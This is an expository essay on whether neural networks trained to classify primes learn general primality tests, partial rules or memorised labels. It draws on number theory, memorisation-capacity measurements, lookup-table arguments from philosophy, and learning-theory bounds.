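# Do neural networks learn algorithms or memorise labels? The evidence from primality and other tasks with very large input spaces

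## The question, and the number theory it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. To build a classifier, researchers gather training examples, each an input paired with its correct answer (the label), and a program gradually adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels on most of the examples. Nobody writes the rule that the finished network applies, so when it classifies well, it may be carrying out a procedure that solves the task, or it may hold something closer to a record of the examples.

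Primality is a convenient task for studying this question. A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, such as 7 or 13; any other whole number above 1 is composite. Every input has a definite right answer, a computer can produce as many labelled examples as needed, and there is no largest input. Mathematicians also have several exact procedures for testing primality, which researchers can compare with what a network does.

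Suppose that a network classifies the whole numbers between one million and three million as prime or composite and gets 93% of them right. There are 78,498 primes up to one million and 216,816 up to three million, so 138,318 of the 2,000,000 numbers in this range, or 6.9%, are prime. A program that outputs "composite" for every number, without looking at it, is therefore right 93.1% of the time. Always giving the more common answer is called the base-rate guess, and real networks do settle on it. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, trained networks on the numbers up to one million and tested them on this same range. At one training setting, the network labelled every composite correctly and found no primes.

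### What a score measures

Accuracy hides this failure because it combines the two classes, whereas recall and precision are calculated for each class separately. Recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the numbers it assigns to a class that belong there. The base-rate guess has a recall of 100% for composites and 0% for primes. A program that always outputs "prime" has 100% recall for primes but only 6.9% precision, so neither measure is much use without the other.

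A simple rule shows how far the three figures can diverge: call a number composite if 2, 3 or 5 divides it, and prime otherwise. Between one and three million, 533,334 numbers get through, and all 138,318 primes are among them. The rule's recall for primes is 100%, its precision is 26% and its accuracy is 80%. By accuracy it is about thirteen points worse than a program that ignores its input, although it plainly contains some number theory and the other program contains none. (One of the networks that Lee and Kim trained comes within about a percentage point of all three figures.)

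Balancing the test does not remove the difficulty. If half of the test numbers are primes and half are composites, the accuracy of the base-rate guess falls to 50%, but the accuracy of the rule about 2, 3 and 5 rises to 89%, because it gets every prime right and 79% of the composites. A reader who saw only the 89% could easily mistake it for evidence of a deeper method.

The choice of test numbers also matters. A held-out test uses inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, but none that were used in training. An out-of-range test uses inputs that are larger or longer than any used in training. Lee and Kim's test is out-of-range, since they trained on numbers up to one million and tested on numbers from there upward.

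### Three explanations for a good score

Memorisation means answering from stored input-label pairs, so that performance does not carry over to inputs never seen. A general test is a procedure of fixed description that gives the right answer on every input in the domain, seen or unseen. Between them lies the partial rule, a procedure that does carry over to unseen inputs but is right only for some classes of them. The rule about 2, 3 and 5 is an example. (A lookup table, with one stored answer for each possible input, would also be right everywhere, but for numbers of a hundred digits no machine could hold one.)

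Suppose that 1,000,001, 1,000,002 and 1,000,003 were all absent from the training set. The first is 101 × 9,901, the second is even and the third is prime. A network that has only memorised has no stored label for any of them. If it falls back on the base-rate guess, it gets the two composites right and the prime wrong. The partial rule gets the even number and the prime right but wrongly calls 1,000,001 prime, because its smallest prime factor is 101. A general test gets all three right. Memorisation and the partial rule therefore both score two out of three on this tiny sample, but they get different numbers wrong.

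Discussions of what networks learn usually contrast memorising with generalising, and usually use a held-out test to decide between them. Held-out tests detect memorisation well, because a network that has memorised its training examples is accurate on them and much less accurate on new ones. They are much less useful for distinguishing a partial rule from a general primality test. The rule about 2, 3 and 5 makes mistakes at the same rate on numbers inside and outside the training set, so a held-out test shows no gap. A network that follows this rule generalises, but it has not learned what a prime is.

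A single network can combine these mechanisms. For example, it can apply a partial rule that is right for about 80% of inputs and store the labels of the training examples on which the rule fails. Such a network would score 100% on its training examples and about 80% on held-out ones, and calling it either a memoriser or a generaliser would describe only part of what it does.

The border between a partial rule and a general test also depends on the domain. Consider a procedure that divides by every prime up to 1,732 and then stops. Every composite number up to three million has a prime factor in that range, so the procedure is a general test on that domain. It first fails at 3,003,289, which is 1,733 × 1,733. On the domain of all whole numbers it is therefore only a partial rule, but no evaluation limited to numbers below three million could show this.

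### How common primes are

The base-rate guess gets better as numbers grow, because primes become rarer. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, gives the number of primes below x as roughly x/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) also gives a more accurate form, the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x. The integral is more useful here because the function inside it is the local density of primes, which means that about one number in ln N is prime near a large number N. At two million, the middle of the test range above, ln N is 14.5. The formula predicts about 137,850 primes among the 2,000,000 numbers in that range, which is within half a percent of the true count.

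A primality classifier's accuracy means very little until one knows the size of the numbers, because primes become rarer as numbers grow. *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024) gives 1,077,871 primes among the 16,777,216 integers of up to 24 binary digits, so always answering "composite" is right 93.6% of the time. At 128 binary digits, which Valiant and Wootters (2026) mention in *Primality Testing* as a minimum size for the primes in RSA encryption, only about 1.1% of integers are prime, and the same answer is right almost 99% of the time.

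Precision, by contrast, falls as the numbers get larger. The rule about 2, 3 and 5 lets through 8 numbers in every 30 at any size, but primes become rarer, so its precision near N is about 3.75/ln N, which is 26% at two million and 10% at 10^16. Recall is measured within one class, so it does not depend on how common that class is. *Neural Prime Sieves* (2026) therefore uses recall to compare a network's performance across ranges nine orders of magnitude apart. Its network receives numbers already known to be prime and sorts them into families, such as the twin primes, which come in pairs that differ by two.

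### From trial division to AKS

The oldest general test that a network might learn is trial division. To test 91, it divides by 2, 3 and 5, which leave remainders, and then by 7, which goes in exactly 13 times. The search can stop at the square root of the number being tested, N, because if N is a product of two factors, at least one of them is no larger than the root. The method is always right, but it is impractical for large N because the number of divisions grows in proportion to the square root, which is about 1.8 × 10^19 for a 128-digit binary number.

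Faster tests don't look for factors. They use residues, the remainders that numbers leave when divided by a fixed modulus. For example, 17 leaves 2 modulo 5. By Fermat's little theorem, if N is prime, then a^N and a leave the same remainder modulo N for every whole number a. The Fermat test checks this for a chosen base a. If the remainders differ, N is composite.

The power looks enormous, but repeated squaring keeps it small. To compute 2^91 modulo 91, start from 2 and keep squaring, reducing modulo 91 each time:

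- 2^2 leaves 4
- 2^4 leaves 16
- 2^8 leaves 74
- 2^16 leaves 16
- 2^32 leaves 74
- 2^64 leaves 16

Since 91 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, 2^91 has the same remainder when divided by 91 as 16 × 16 × 74 × 4 × 2, which is 37. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 2, so 91 is composite. This calculation takes six squarings and four multiplications. For a number with 128 binary digits, it takes at most 127 of each, while trial division takes about 10^19 steps.

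The converse of the theorem is false, so some composites also pass the test. *Primality proving* (2023), MIT lecture notes by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, gives the example 341 = 11 × 31. Dividing 2^341 by 341 leaves a remainder of 2, as it would if 341 were prime. Base 3 shows that 341 is composite, because 3^341 leaves 168 instead of 3. No base does this for a Carmichael number, which is a composite N for which a^N leaves the same remainder as a modulo N for every whole number a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

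The reason lies in its factors. Modulo a prime p, any base that p does not divide gives 1 when raised to the power p − 1. For the factors 3, 11 and 17 these powers are 2, 10 and 16, and all of them happen to divide 560. So a^560 leaves 1 modulo each factor, and hence modulo 561, for every base that shares no factor with 561. Multiplying by a once more gives back a, exactly as if 561 were prime. (Bases that do share a factor satisfy the condition too.)

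There are infinitely many Carmichael numbers, but they are very rare. According to the MIT notes, there are 20,138,200 below 10^21, about one in fifty trillion. Valiant and Wootters prove that for any other composite, a random base shows that the number is composite at least half of the time, so a few repetitions make an error unlikely. The Fermat test with several random bases is thus an extreme example of a partial rule, because it would look like a general test on any random sample of numbers that a researcher could realistically draw.

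The Miller–Rabin test closes the gap by using one more fact about primes. Modulo a prime p, only 1 and −1 have a square equal to 1. (If p divides a² − 1 = (a − 1)(a + 1), it divides one of the factors.) Modulo an odd composite with two or more different prime factors, 1 has other square roots, and the test looks for them. It writes N − 1 as an odd number t times a power of 2, computes a^t modulo N, then squares repeatedly until the exponent reaches N − 1. If N is prime, the sequence either starts at 1 or reaches −1 before it reaches 1. Any other sequence proves that N is composite.

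For 561, N − 1 is 560 = 16 × 35. With base 2, the MIT notes compute that 2^35 leaves a remainder of 263 when divided by 561, and that repeated squaring then leaves 166, 67 and 1. The Fermat test checks only the final 1, so 561 passes. Miller–Rabin also checks the 67 before it. Since 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 but is neither 1 nor 560 (which is −1 modulo 561), 561 cannot be prime. A prime passes Miller–Rabin for every base, while for any odd composite at least three quarters of the possible bases prove that it is composite. The probability that a given odd composite passes with twenty random bases is therefore below one in a trillion.

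Miller (1976), in *Riemann's Hypothesis and Tests for Primality*, showed that the test can be made deterministic and still be fast if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. Bach (1990), in *Explicit bounds for primality testing and related problems*, supplied explicit constants, which make it enough to try every base up to 2(ln N)². For a 128-bit number, that is under 16,000 bases. The test needs the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which was an open problem until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records the computer checks that confirmed the proof. Miller's deterministic test is now unconditional.

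In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published AKS, a fast deterministic test that needs no unproven hypothesis. It replaces the numbers in Fermat's theorem with polynomials. N is prime exactly when (x + 1)^N and x^N + 1 have the same coefficients modulo N. For N = 5, the middle coefficients of (x + 1)^N are 5, 10, 10 and 5, all divisible by 5. For N = 4, they are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not divisible by 4. Computing every coefficient would take longer than trial division, so AKS treats x^r as equal to 1 for some small r, to shorten the polynomials, and checks a family of similar identities. Even in the improved version, the running time grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of digits, compared with roughly the square for one round of Miller–Rabin, and nobody uses AKS in practice.

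So short, fast general tests exist, and a network that contained one would not need to be large by modern standards, but training might not find one. The Alignment Research Center's post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a hypothetical training process that arrives at the Fermat test and does not progress beyond it. Miller–Rabin and AKS resemble the Fermat test in structure, but according to the post there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into either of them automatically, and both are somewhat more complex, so they might be harder to learn. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first found a stronger test of comparable speed.

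### How the number reaches the network

All of these procedures start with N as a number ready for division. A network instead receives a row of input values, and the encoding, which is how those values represent N, determines how much computation remains.

With binary digits as input, the last digit alone gives the parity, so a network can use it to reject half of all numbers. Divisibility by 3 is much harder to detect because it depends on every digit. The place values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on leave remainders that alternate between 1 and 2 on division by 3. For example, 21 is 10101 in binary. Its three ones are in places with remainder 1, and these remainders add up to 3, so the number is divisible by 3. Changing any one of the five digits adds or subtracts a power of 2, which is never a multiple of 3, so the result is no longer divisible by 3. In a long number, a few of the digits give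 almost no information about whether the number is divisible by 3.

In decimal, the last digit determines whether a number is divisible by 2 or by 5, but testing for 3 takes the sum of all the digits, and testing for 7 takes a weighted sum whose weights, starting from the last digit, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. In general, the last digit in base b settles divisibility only by the primes that divide b. An encoding can also include residues directly. *Neural Prime Sieves* does this with residues modulo primorials, the products 2 × 3 = 6, 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 and so on. A network that receives a number's residue modulo 30 can tell whether the number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5 without doing any arithmetic, so its success at this is due as much to the encoding as to the training.

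An encoding can supply residues even if its description doesn't mention them. Lee and Kim place each number at one point in a grid of 150 × 150 × 150 cells. By their formula, the three coordinates are the number's digits in base 150. Since 150 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 5, the last coordinate determines whether the number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Of the 150 positions along that axis, 110 contain only multiples of 2, 3 or 5. A network that learns to output "composite" for those positions and "prime" for the other 40 has learned the partial rule. The number 1,000,001 has the coordinates 44, 66 and 101. Position 101 is one of the 40, so the partial rule wrongly labels the number prime. To classify it correctly, a network would have to combine the last coordinate with the other two.

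## Why a stored table cannot cover a large domain

A list of the 25 primes below 100 is enough to test any number up to 100 for primality. No list could be long enough to do the same for hundred-digit numbers, so anything that classifies them all correctly must do more than look them up. Philosophers and computer scientists developed this argument in a debate about intelligence, over whether a machine could give every right answer using only stored answers.

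### Levesque's summation room

Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, imagines a room whose occupant cannot add. The occupant receives a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers and has a book, Book A, with ten billion chapters. Each chapter has ten billion sections, each section has ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number on the sheet selects the chapter, the second selects the section, and at the end of the trail there is a number to copy out, which is the sum. To people outside, the room seems to add. Levesque agrees that nobody inside is adding. But Book A would need 10^200 entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. (The usual estimate is nearer 10^80, which is worse for the book.)

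Storing only part of the table does not help. Levesque estimated that a store of 10^20 numbers was about the largest anyone could build in 2009. The chance that it would contain a list drawn at random from the 10^200 possible lists is 10^−180.

Book B, by contrast, is a pamphlet with a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and four short procedures for carrying and for moving from column to column. It gives the same answers as Book A, and Levesque argues that a person who memorises it has learned to add. He says the same of Book C, which amounts to addition in base 10^10. It relies on a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and uses the device once for each number on the sheet. So the size of Book A's table doesn't disqualify it. Books B and C need at most another page or so to handle longer lists, whereas Book A has no entry for a twenty-first number.

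The argument does not work for small domains. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device in Book C would do it in one step, which Levesque would not count as adding.

He also draws the stronger conclusion that once lookup is impossible, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart and combine the pieces, which is addition. This inference is more convincing for sums than for primes. A guess at a sum of up to twelve digits is practically never right. But a primality label is a single bit, and always answering "composite" is right for 96% of numbers up to 10^12, so a program can do well on primes with neither a table nor a general test.

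### Block's machine and McDermott's count

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. His example is a machine with a stored table of every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. The machine would pass for a person, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Similarly, a table and the Miller–Rabin primality test could give identical outputs on any finite domain, and no input from that domain would then tell them apart.

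Levesque replies that a "sufficiently large" table may be impossibly large. McDermott (2013) calculated the size in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Even if the judge may type no more than 85 words at a time, nearly all of them from a list of the 10,000 most common, there are about 3.3 × 10^367 possible inputs at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than anything physicists can measure. For fifty exchanges, McDermott gives a total of about 10^17,500 entries. (The fiftieth power of 10^367 is 10^18,350, but either table would be far too large to store.) Shieber (2014) states the conclusion in his title, *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*.

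Block knew the table was too big to be made of ordinary matter, and suggested that it might exist in a place where matter is infinitely divisible. His claim was about what is conceivable. But a trained network occupies a known amount of memory, so its size is evidence about what it can contain.

McDermott insists that the table must be exhaustive, since any trick that shrinks it turns it into a program. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. An exhaustive table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program needs only one branch and a place to store the name. Similarly, leaving the even numbers out of a table of primes and rejecting them by their last digit makes the table shorter but adds a partial rule.

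McDermott also asks where the entries come from. Software could generate Block's table from a program that models a mind, by doing all the program's calculations in advance, and he argues that nobody could then dismiss the table as unintelligent. Someone likewise has to run a sieve (a procedure that crosses out multiples) to fill a table of primes. A network in training receives labels only for its training examples, so even with unlimited memory it could not list the labels of numbers it had never received. When researchers know that the training set was a small random sample, this alone rules out a full table. Counting memory matters more when the training data are enormous or unknown, as they often are for language models.

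### How short a table can be

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) turns the size argument into an inequality. Suppose we know a program's length but cannot see its contents, and we check its outputs on more and more inputs. A table needs an entry for every input it gets right, while a program that calculates a function stays the same length however many inputs we check. So if the correct answers would fill a table longer than the program, the program is not a table.

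This argument is safe only if it uses the shortest possible table, which gives the most common entries the shortest codes. A table of n input-output pairs has 2n entries, and the best code for an entry that occurs k times has about log2(2n/k) bits. If all the entries differ, the table takes 2n × log2(2n) bits, or about 22,000 bits for a thousand pairs.

Primality has only two outputs, and Harwood notes that functions with few outputs take little space to store. In a table that lists each input with its label, the inputs would take up nearly all the bits, but the table may not need to store them. If it covers every whole number from 1 upwards, each label's position identifies its number. A commenter on the post raises a related case, in which a hash function (a fixed formula that turns any input into a position) assigns each input a place in the table. A cautious estimate for primes therefore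 counts only the bits in the labels.

Harwood cautions that a program too short to be a table may still compute a different function that happens to agree with the intended one on every input tried.

### How many bits a network stores

A parameter is usually a 16-bit or 32-bit number, so it can store at most 16 or 32 bits. Training uses much less of this space. A language model may predict a sentence well because it stored that sentence or because it learned the language, so measuring storage requires ruling out learning. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) did this by training models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. They estimated that GPT-type models store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

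*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the measurement. Each sequence has 64 tokens (the units in which a language model handles text), drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. One token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a trained model gives a sequence probability p, an encoder that uses the model's predictions can write it in −log2 p bits. If that comes to 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604. On random sequences outside the training set, the reduction from 704 bits stayed below 0.25 bits. As the number of training sequences grows, the total reduction across them levels off, and this plateau is the model's capacity.

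Tan and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.95 bits per parameter in a model with 2.2 million parameters, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues report for training in 32-bit arithmetic. With a sixteenth as much training, they measured only 3.04, so a short experiment underestimates capacity. Adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen model, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter.

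Other methods give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and found that they stored 2 bits per parameter. According to the paper's 2024 version, reaching that capacity takes about 1,000 exposures to each fact. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits does not reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduces it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the earlier estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only about 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer networks trained on random labels. Learning random labels is closer to classifying numbers than predicting text is.

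One recent result seems to break this pattern, but only when the embedding table is left out of the parameter count. This table holds one trained list of numbers for each name or relation that can occur in the input. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. In their experiments, the number of facts that a one-layer model could store grew exponentially with its width. A model with only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table stored their largest set, which had 49,920 random facts of about 14 bits each. That would be about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, but the embedding table grows with the number of names and contains 99% of the model's parameters. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits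 per parameter for their six largest sets, with signs of levelling off. A network that receives a number digit by digit has only two or ten input symbols, so it cannot gain storage from a large embedding table.

The same paper cites a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorise N labels with a number of parameters that grows only as √N, apart from logarithmic factors. But N arbitrary yes-or-no labels still take N bits to store, so each of the roughly √N parameters must hold about √N bits. For a trillion labels, that is about a million bits per parameter.

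### The primes up to 10^12

There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to 10^12, or 3.76% of the numbers in that range. An efficient code gives rarer labels longer codewords, so each prime takes log2(1/0.0376) = 4.73 bits and each composite takes 0.055 bits. The average is 0.23 bits per number, so the whole table takes 2.3 × 10^11 bits. Storing it would require a network of about 64 billion parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or nearly 300 billion at Song and Ye's figure.

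(A program of a few lines can print the same list, so the list contains far less information than this in the sense of description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. But that program calculates. A table that uses no arithmetic has to treat the primes as though they were scattered at random.)

Now let a rule deal with the multiples of 2, 3 and 5. It settles 73% of the numbers, yet the table shrinks by only about a third, to 1.6 × 10^11 bits. The rule has removed composites that were cheap to store, and among the numbers that remain 14% are prime, so each label is harder to predict and costs 0.59 bits. Dividing by more primes continues the trend:

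| Rule applied first | Score of the rule alone on half primes, half composites | Bits to store what the rule leaves open | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "composite") | 50% | 2.3 × 10^11 | 64 billion |
| Divide by 2, 3 and 5 | 88% | 1.6 × 10^11 | 43 billion |
| Divide by the 25 primes below 100 | 96% | 1.1 × 10^11 | 30 billion |
| Divide by the 168 primes below 1,000 | 98% | 8 × 10^10 | 22 billion |
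| Fermat test with base 2 | over 99.9999% | 4 × 10^6 | 1.1 million |

The last row is so different because only 101,629 odd composites below 10^12 pass the Fermat test with base 2. Storing them at 40 bits each takes about 4 million bits.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network of 35 million parameters can store about 126 million bits, roughly 1/1,800 of the full table. Even if training used all 32 bits of every parameter, the network would hold less than 1% of the table, so the conclusion does not depend on which measurement of capacity is right.

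The network could, however, store its whole training set. A million labels carry at most a million bits, under 1% of what this network can store, and even a list of every training number with its label would need only 41 million bits. Perfect accuracy on the training set is therefore no evidence that the network has learned a rule, and networks can fit even labels that were assigned at random. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models need fewer presentations of a sequence to memorise it, and that large ones can do so after a single presentation.

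A network with room to memorise its training examples will not necessarily do so. Song and Ye trained networks of many sizes on division modulo a prime, using half of all possible questions, to study grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on unseen inputs long after a network has fitted its training examples. Smaller networks that had plenty of room to memorise the training set still generalised without delay, and only the larger ones memorised first. Song and Ye's explanation is that the time needed to memorise falls faster with network size than the time needed to generalise. Counting bits can therefore show that a table is too large for a network, but it cannot show whether the network contains a table that would fit.

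### What fresh inputs rule out

Suppose the network of 35 million parameters trains on a million random numbers up to 10^12, and a researcher then tests it on 10,000 new ones, half of them prime. The stored labels cover one number in a million, so only about one such test set in a hundred would contain any training number. A network that could only recall labels would have to guess, and it would score 50%, give or take about half a point. A score of 60% would therefore show that the network calculates something from the digits, but the table above shows that even 88% or 96% takes little calculation.

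A network can also score well on its training numbers by combining a partial rule with stored exceptions. If it rules out multiples of 2, 3 and 5, it needs only about 157,000 bits, a tiny part of its capacity, to record which of the remaining training numbers are prime. It could not store the exceptions for the whole domain, and the ones it has stored are almost useless on fresh numbers, so its score on those numbers measures only the rule.

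The Fermat test is a harder case because its exceptions for the whole domain do fit in a network, so counting bits cannot rule out a stored list. A network with the test and a list of the 101,629 composites that the test wrongly passes would be right on every number up to 10^12. Training on a million random numbers would be very unlikely to produce the list, since such a sample contains on average only 0.1 of these composites. But a test on 10,000 new numbers would almost never include one either, so a network with the Fermat test alone, one with the list added and one with a general primality test would all almost certainly get every answer right.

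## What learning theory says about primes

A test on fresh numbers measures how well one trained network does, while learning theorists try to prove in advance how many examples a learner needs to do well on such a test. The answer depends on how the learner chooses among the rules that fit its examples. If it always chooses the shortest, it needs surprisingly few examples to learn primality. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) prove this for neural networks in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, with primality as their main example.

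### The shortest network that fits

Their proof starts from a small programming language. A program has a fixed number of variables, which hold non-negative whole numbers. It can set a variable, add, subtract, multiply by a constant, compare two values, choose between two values with an if statement, and repeat a block of statements with a for loop. The language has no arrays or while loops, and multiplying two variables requires a loop of additions.

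To test a number n, their program runs through every pair of numbers from 2 to n, multiplies them, and counts the pairs whose product is n. If the count is above zero, n is composite. This is far slower than trial division, but the theorem doesn't depend on running time, and the program needs only 11 statements and 9 variables.

The next step turns the program into a network of ReLU units. A ReLU unit, written σ, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Each variable gets a node and each statement gets a few layers. For example, the expression

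σ(x + 1) + σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x)

equals 1 when x is 0 and equals 0 at every other whole number. With x set to the product minus n, it checks whether the product is n. A for loop becomes B + 1 copies of the same block of layers, where B is an upper limit on the values that the variables can reach. A flag cancels the effect of the copies that come after the loop has ended.

The resulting network is enormous, but its description is short, because "repeat this block B + 1 times" takes few symbols. Chatterjee and Sudijono write out a network's weights in an alphabet of ten symbols that includes a repeat sign, and define the network's description length as the length of the shortest such text. A program with L statements and V variables gives a network whose description length is at most a constant times L³V² ln B. Their learner picks a network with the shortest description among all those that fit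 n random examples perfectly. The chosen network's average probability of error on a new input is at most a constant times L³V² ln B / n.

The proof works by counting. Let s be the limit on the description length of the network built from the program. With ten symbols there are only about 10^s texts of up to that length, so there are at most about 10^s networks to consider. A network that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits n random examples only if all of them miss its errors, which has probability (1 − ε)^n. A rule that is wrong on a fifth of inputs, for instance, fits 1,000 random examples with probability 0.8^1000, or about 10^−97. Once n is several times s/ε, even 10^s bad networks are very unlikely to include one that fits. The network built from the program always fits, because the program produced the labels. So the shortest network that fits has a description no longer than s, and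 it is almost certainly wrong on less than a share ε of inputs. (The published proof compares pairs of networks, but the idea is the same.)

For primality up to N, the products reach N², so ln B is 2 ln N. L and V do not change with N, so the error is at most a constant times ln N / n. The base-rate guess already has an error of only about 1/ln N, and the learner needs an error far below that to classify the primes themselves well. So n must be much larger than (ln N)², which is only about 763 for N = 10^12.

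The constants change this picture considerably. L³V² is 107,811, and with the factor of 2 from ln B, n must exceed about 165 million even if the theorem's remaining constant is 1. Chatterjee and Sudijono don't specify that constant, but the steps of their proof (at most 8L distinct layers, each at most 4LV nodes wide) imply a value of roughly 850. This raises the requirement to about 140 billion examples, a seventh of all the numbers up to 10^12. They note that most of the weights are zero, so a more careful count would lower the figure. The guarantee is also more impressive for larger numbers. For numbers of up to a hundred digits, the same calculation gives about 10 trillion examples, a negligible fraction of the domain.

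The network in the proof is too deep to build. The program has three nested loops, and each becomes N² + 1 copies of its contents, so the depth exceeds N^6. For numbers up to 1,000, that is more than 10^18 layers. The shortest network that fits the data might be shallower, but the theorem gives no way to find it, and Chatterjee and Sudijono say they know of no general method except brute-force search. They also say their result does not cover networks trained by gradient descent, the usual procedure of adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the error.

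The shortest network also might not be a general primality test. The Fermat test with base 2 makes so few errors up to 10^12 that it correctly labels every number in a random sample of a million about nine times in ten. If a network for that test had the shortest description, the learner would choose it, and the theorem would be satisfied. Chatterjee and Sudijono mention an extreme case in which the training sample contains only composites. The shortest network would then label every number composite.

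The theorem also holds when a few labels are wrong, because a network can add stored exceptions to a rule, using roughly ln N symbols for each. The wrong labels add an error of up to their share of the examples times a multiple of ln N. The total error has to stay below the density of the primes, so at N = 10^12 only well under 0.13% of the labels can be wrong.

### The argument that primes are random

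Kolpakov and Rocke (2024), in *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI*, argue the opposite, that no machine-learning model can predict the primes reliably, whatever its training data and computing power. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The primes up to N can be written as a string of N bits, with a 1 in each prime position and a 0 everywhere else. For N = 10 the string is 0110101000. If no program much shorter than N bits could print such a string, it would be algorithmically random, and a learner would have no pattern to find.

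To show that the string is random, they treat the position of each prime as an independent random draw. Locating one prime then takes about ln N units of information. There are about N/ln N primes, so the whole string takes about N units. They infer that when a model predicts where the next N primes will be, at most a fraction ln N / N of its predictions can be correct.

Almost all strings of N bits are incompressible, because there are far more of them than there are short programs. The string of primes is an exception, so applying this fact to it is a mistake. The short program mentioned earlier prints the string, and the only part of the program that grows is the value of N, which takes about log2 N bits.

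Kolpakov and Rocke respond to this objection in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*. They accept that a Turing machine can list the primes and that their independence assumption does not seem to hold fully. They give an upper bound of about N − log2 N bits for the complexity of the primes up to 2^N, and describe the primes as "somewhat compressible". They argue that the original result still holds because N − log2 N and N are asymptotically equal. But the string that records which numbers up to 2^N are prime has 2^N bits, not N. For N = 24, their bound is about 20 bits plus a fixed program, while the string has 16,777,216 bits.

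The estimate would be too high even if the primes were scattered at random. A table of the primes up to 10^12 takes about 0.23 bits per number, as calculated above, so a random string with the same density would compress to less than a quarter of its length. Kolpakov and Rocke get a larger figure because they count the bits for each prime's position separately, as if the order of the list carried information.

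Their limit on predictions fails too. At N = 10^12, ln N / N is about 3 × 10^−11, but a random number of that size is prime 3.6% of the time, and one that isn't a multiple of 2, 3 or 5 is prime 13.6% of the time.

*An Information-Theoretic Upper Bound on Prime Gaps* (Rocke, 2021) makes an earlier version of the argument about finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory. Rocke claims that no such machine can compress the string of primes, and that no machine-learning system can locate the next prime with a success rate above 50%. But a sequence that no finite-state machine can compress must contain 0s and 1s equally often in the long run, whereas the 1s in this string, which mark the primes, become ever rarer. A two-state machine can also predict a 0 at every even position and be right every time after the number 2. Rocke does not extend the claim to all of number theory, and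 allows that machine learning may still produce insights there.

A weaker claim still holds. If a learner cannot do arithmetic on n, or can only test small divisors, some numbers will have labels that are effectively random to it. Its precision therefore falls as the numbers grow, as it does for the rule about 2, 3 and 5. Kolpakov and Rocke's poor results with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, are consistent with this weaker claim and can be explained without the stronger one.

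### What gradient training can find

A theorem about weak learners has to specify the learner, and gradient training is the natural choice for neural networks. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient training with a search through all programs in order of length. If a primality program takes about 160 characters, the same kind of counting argument shows that the first program to fit 100,000 labelled numbers would be at least 99.2% accurate, except with probability 10^−10. There are around 10^337 strings of that length, which is too many to search.

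Singhal and colleagues then trained a network with 75 million parameters on 100,000 examples. It fitted all of them but scored only about 60% on new numbers at every length they tried, from 20 to 100 digits. Half of the test numbers were prime and all the composites ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so guessing would have scored 50%. A program that rejected only the multiples of 3 would have scored about 67%.

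They also tried a faster search, in which a language model receives 100 labelled examples and proposes up to five programs, and a computer keeps the one that does best on another 100. With GPT-5-Thinking and access to tools, this method produced a program that classified all the 100-digit test numbers correctly. In one recorded run, the model first proposed rules based on the last digit and the digit sum, then rules based on residues, and finally the Miller–Rabin test. A few hundred labels can therefore be enough if the model can propose the right program. However, Miller–Rabin was almost certainly in the model's training text, so the labels were needed only to pick it out from other known procedures.

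The best-understood obstacle to gradient training is the parity problem. *The subset parity learning problem* describes it as a game in which one player secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of n bits. The label of a string is 1 if the chosen positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are the first and third of four, 1010 has label 0 and 1001 has label 1.

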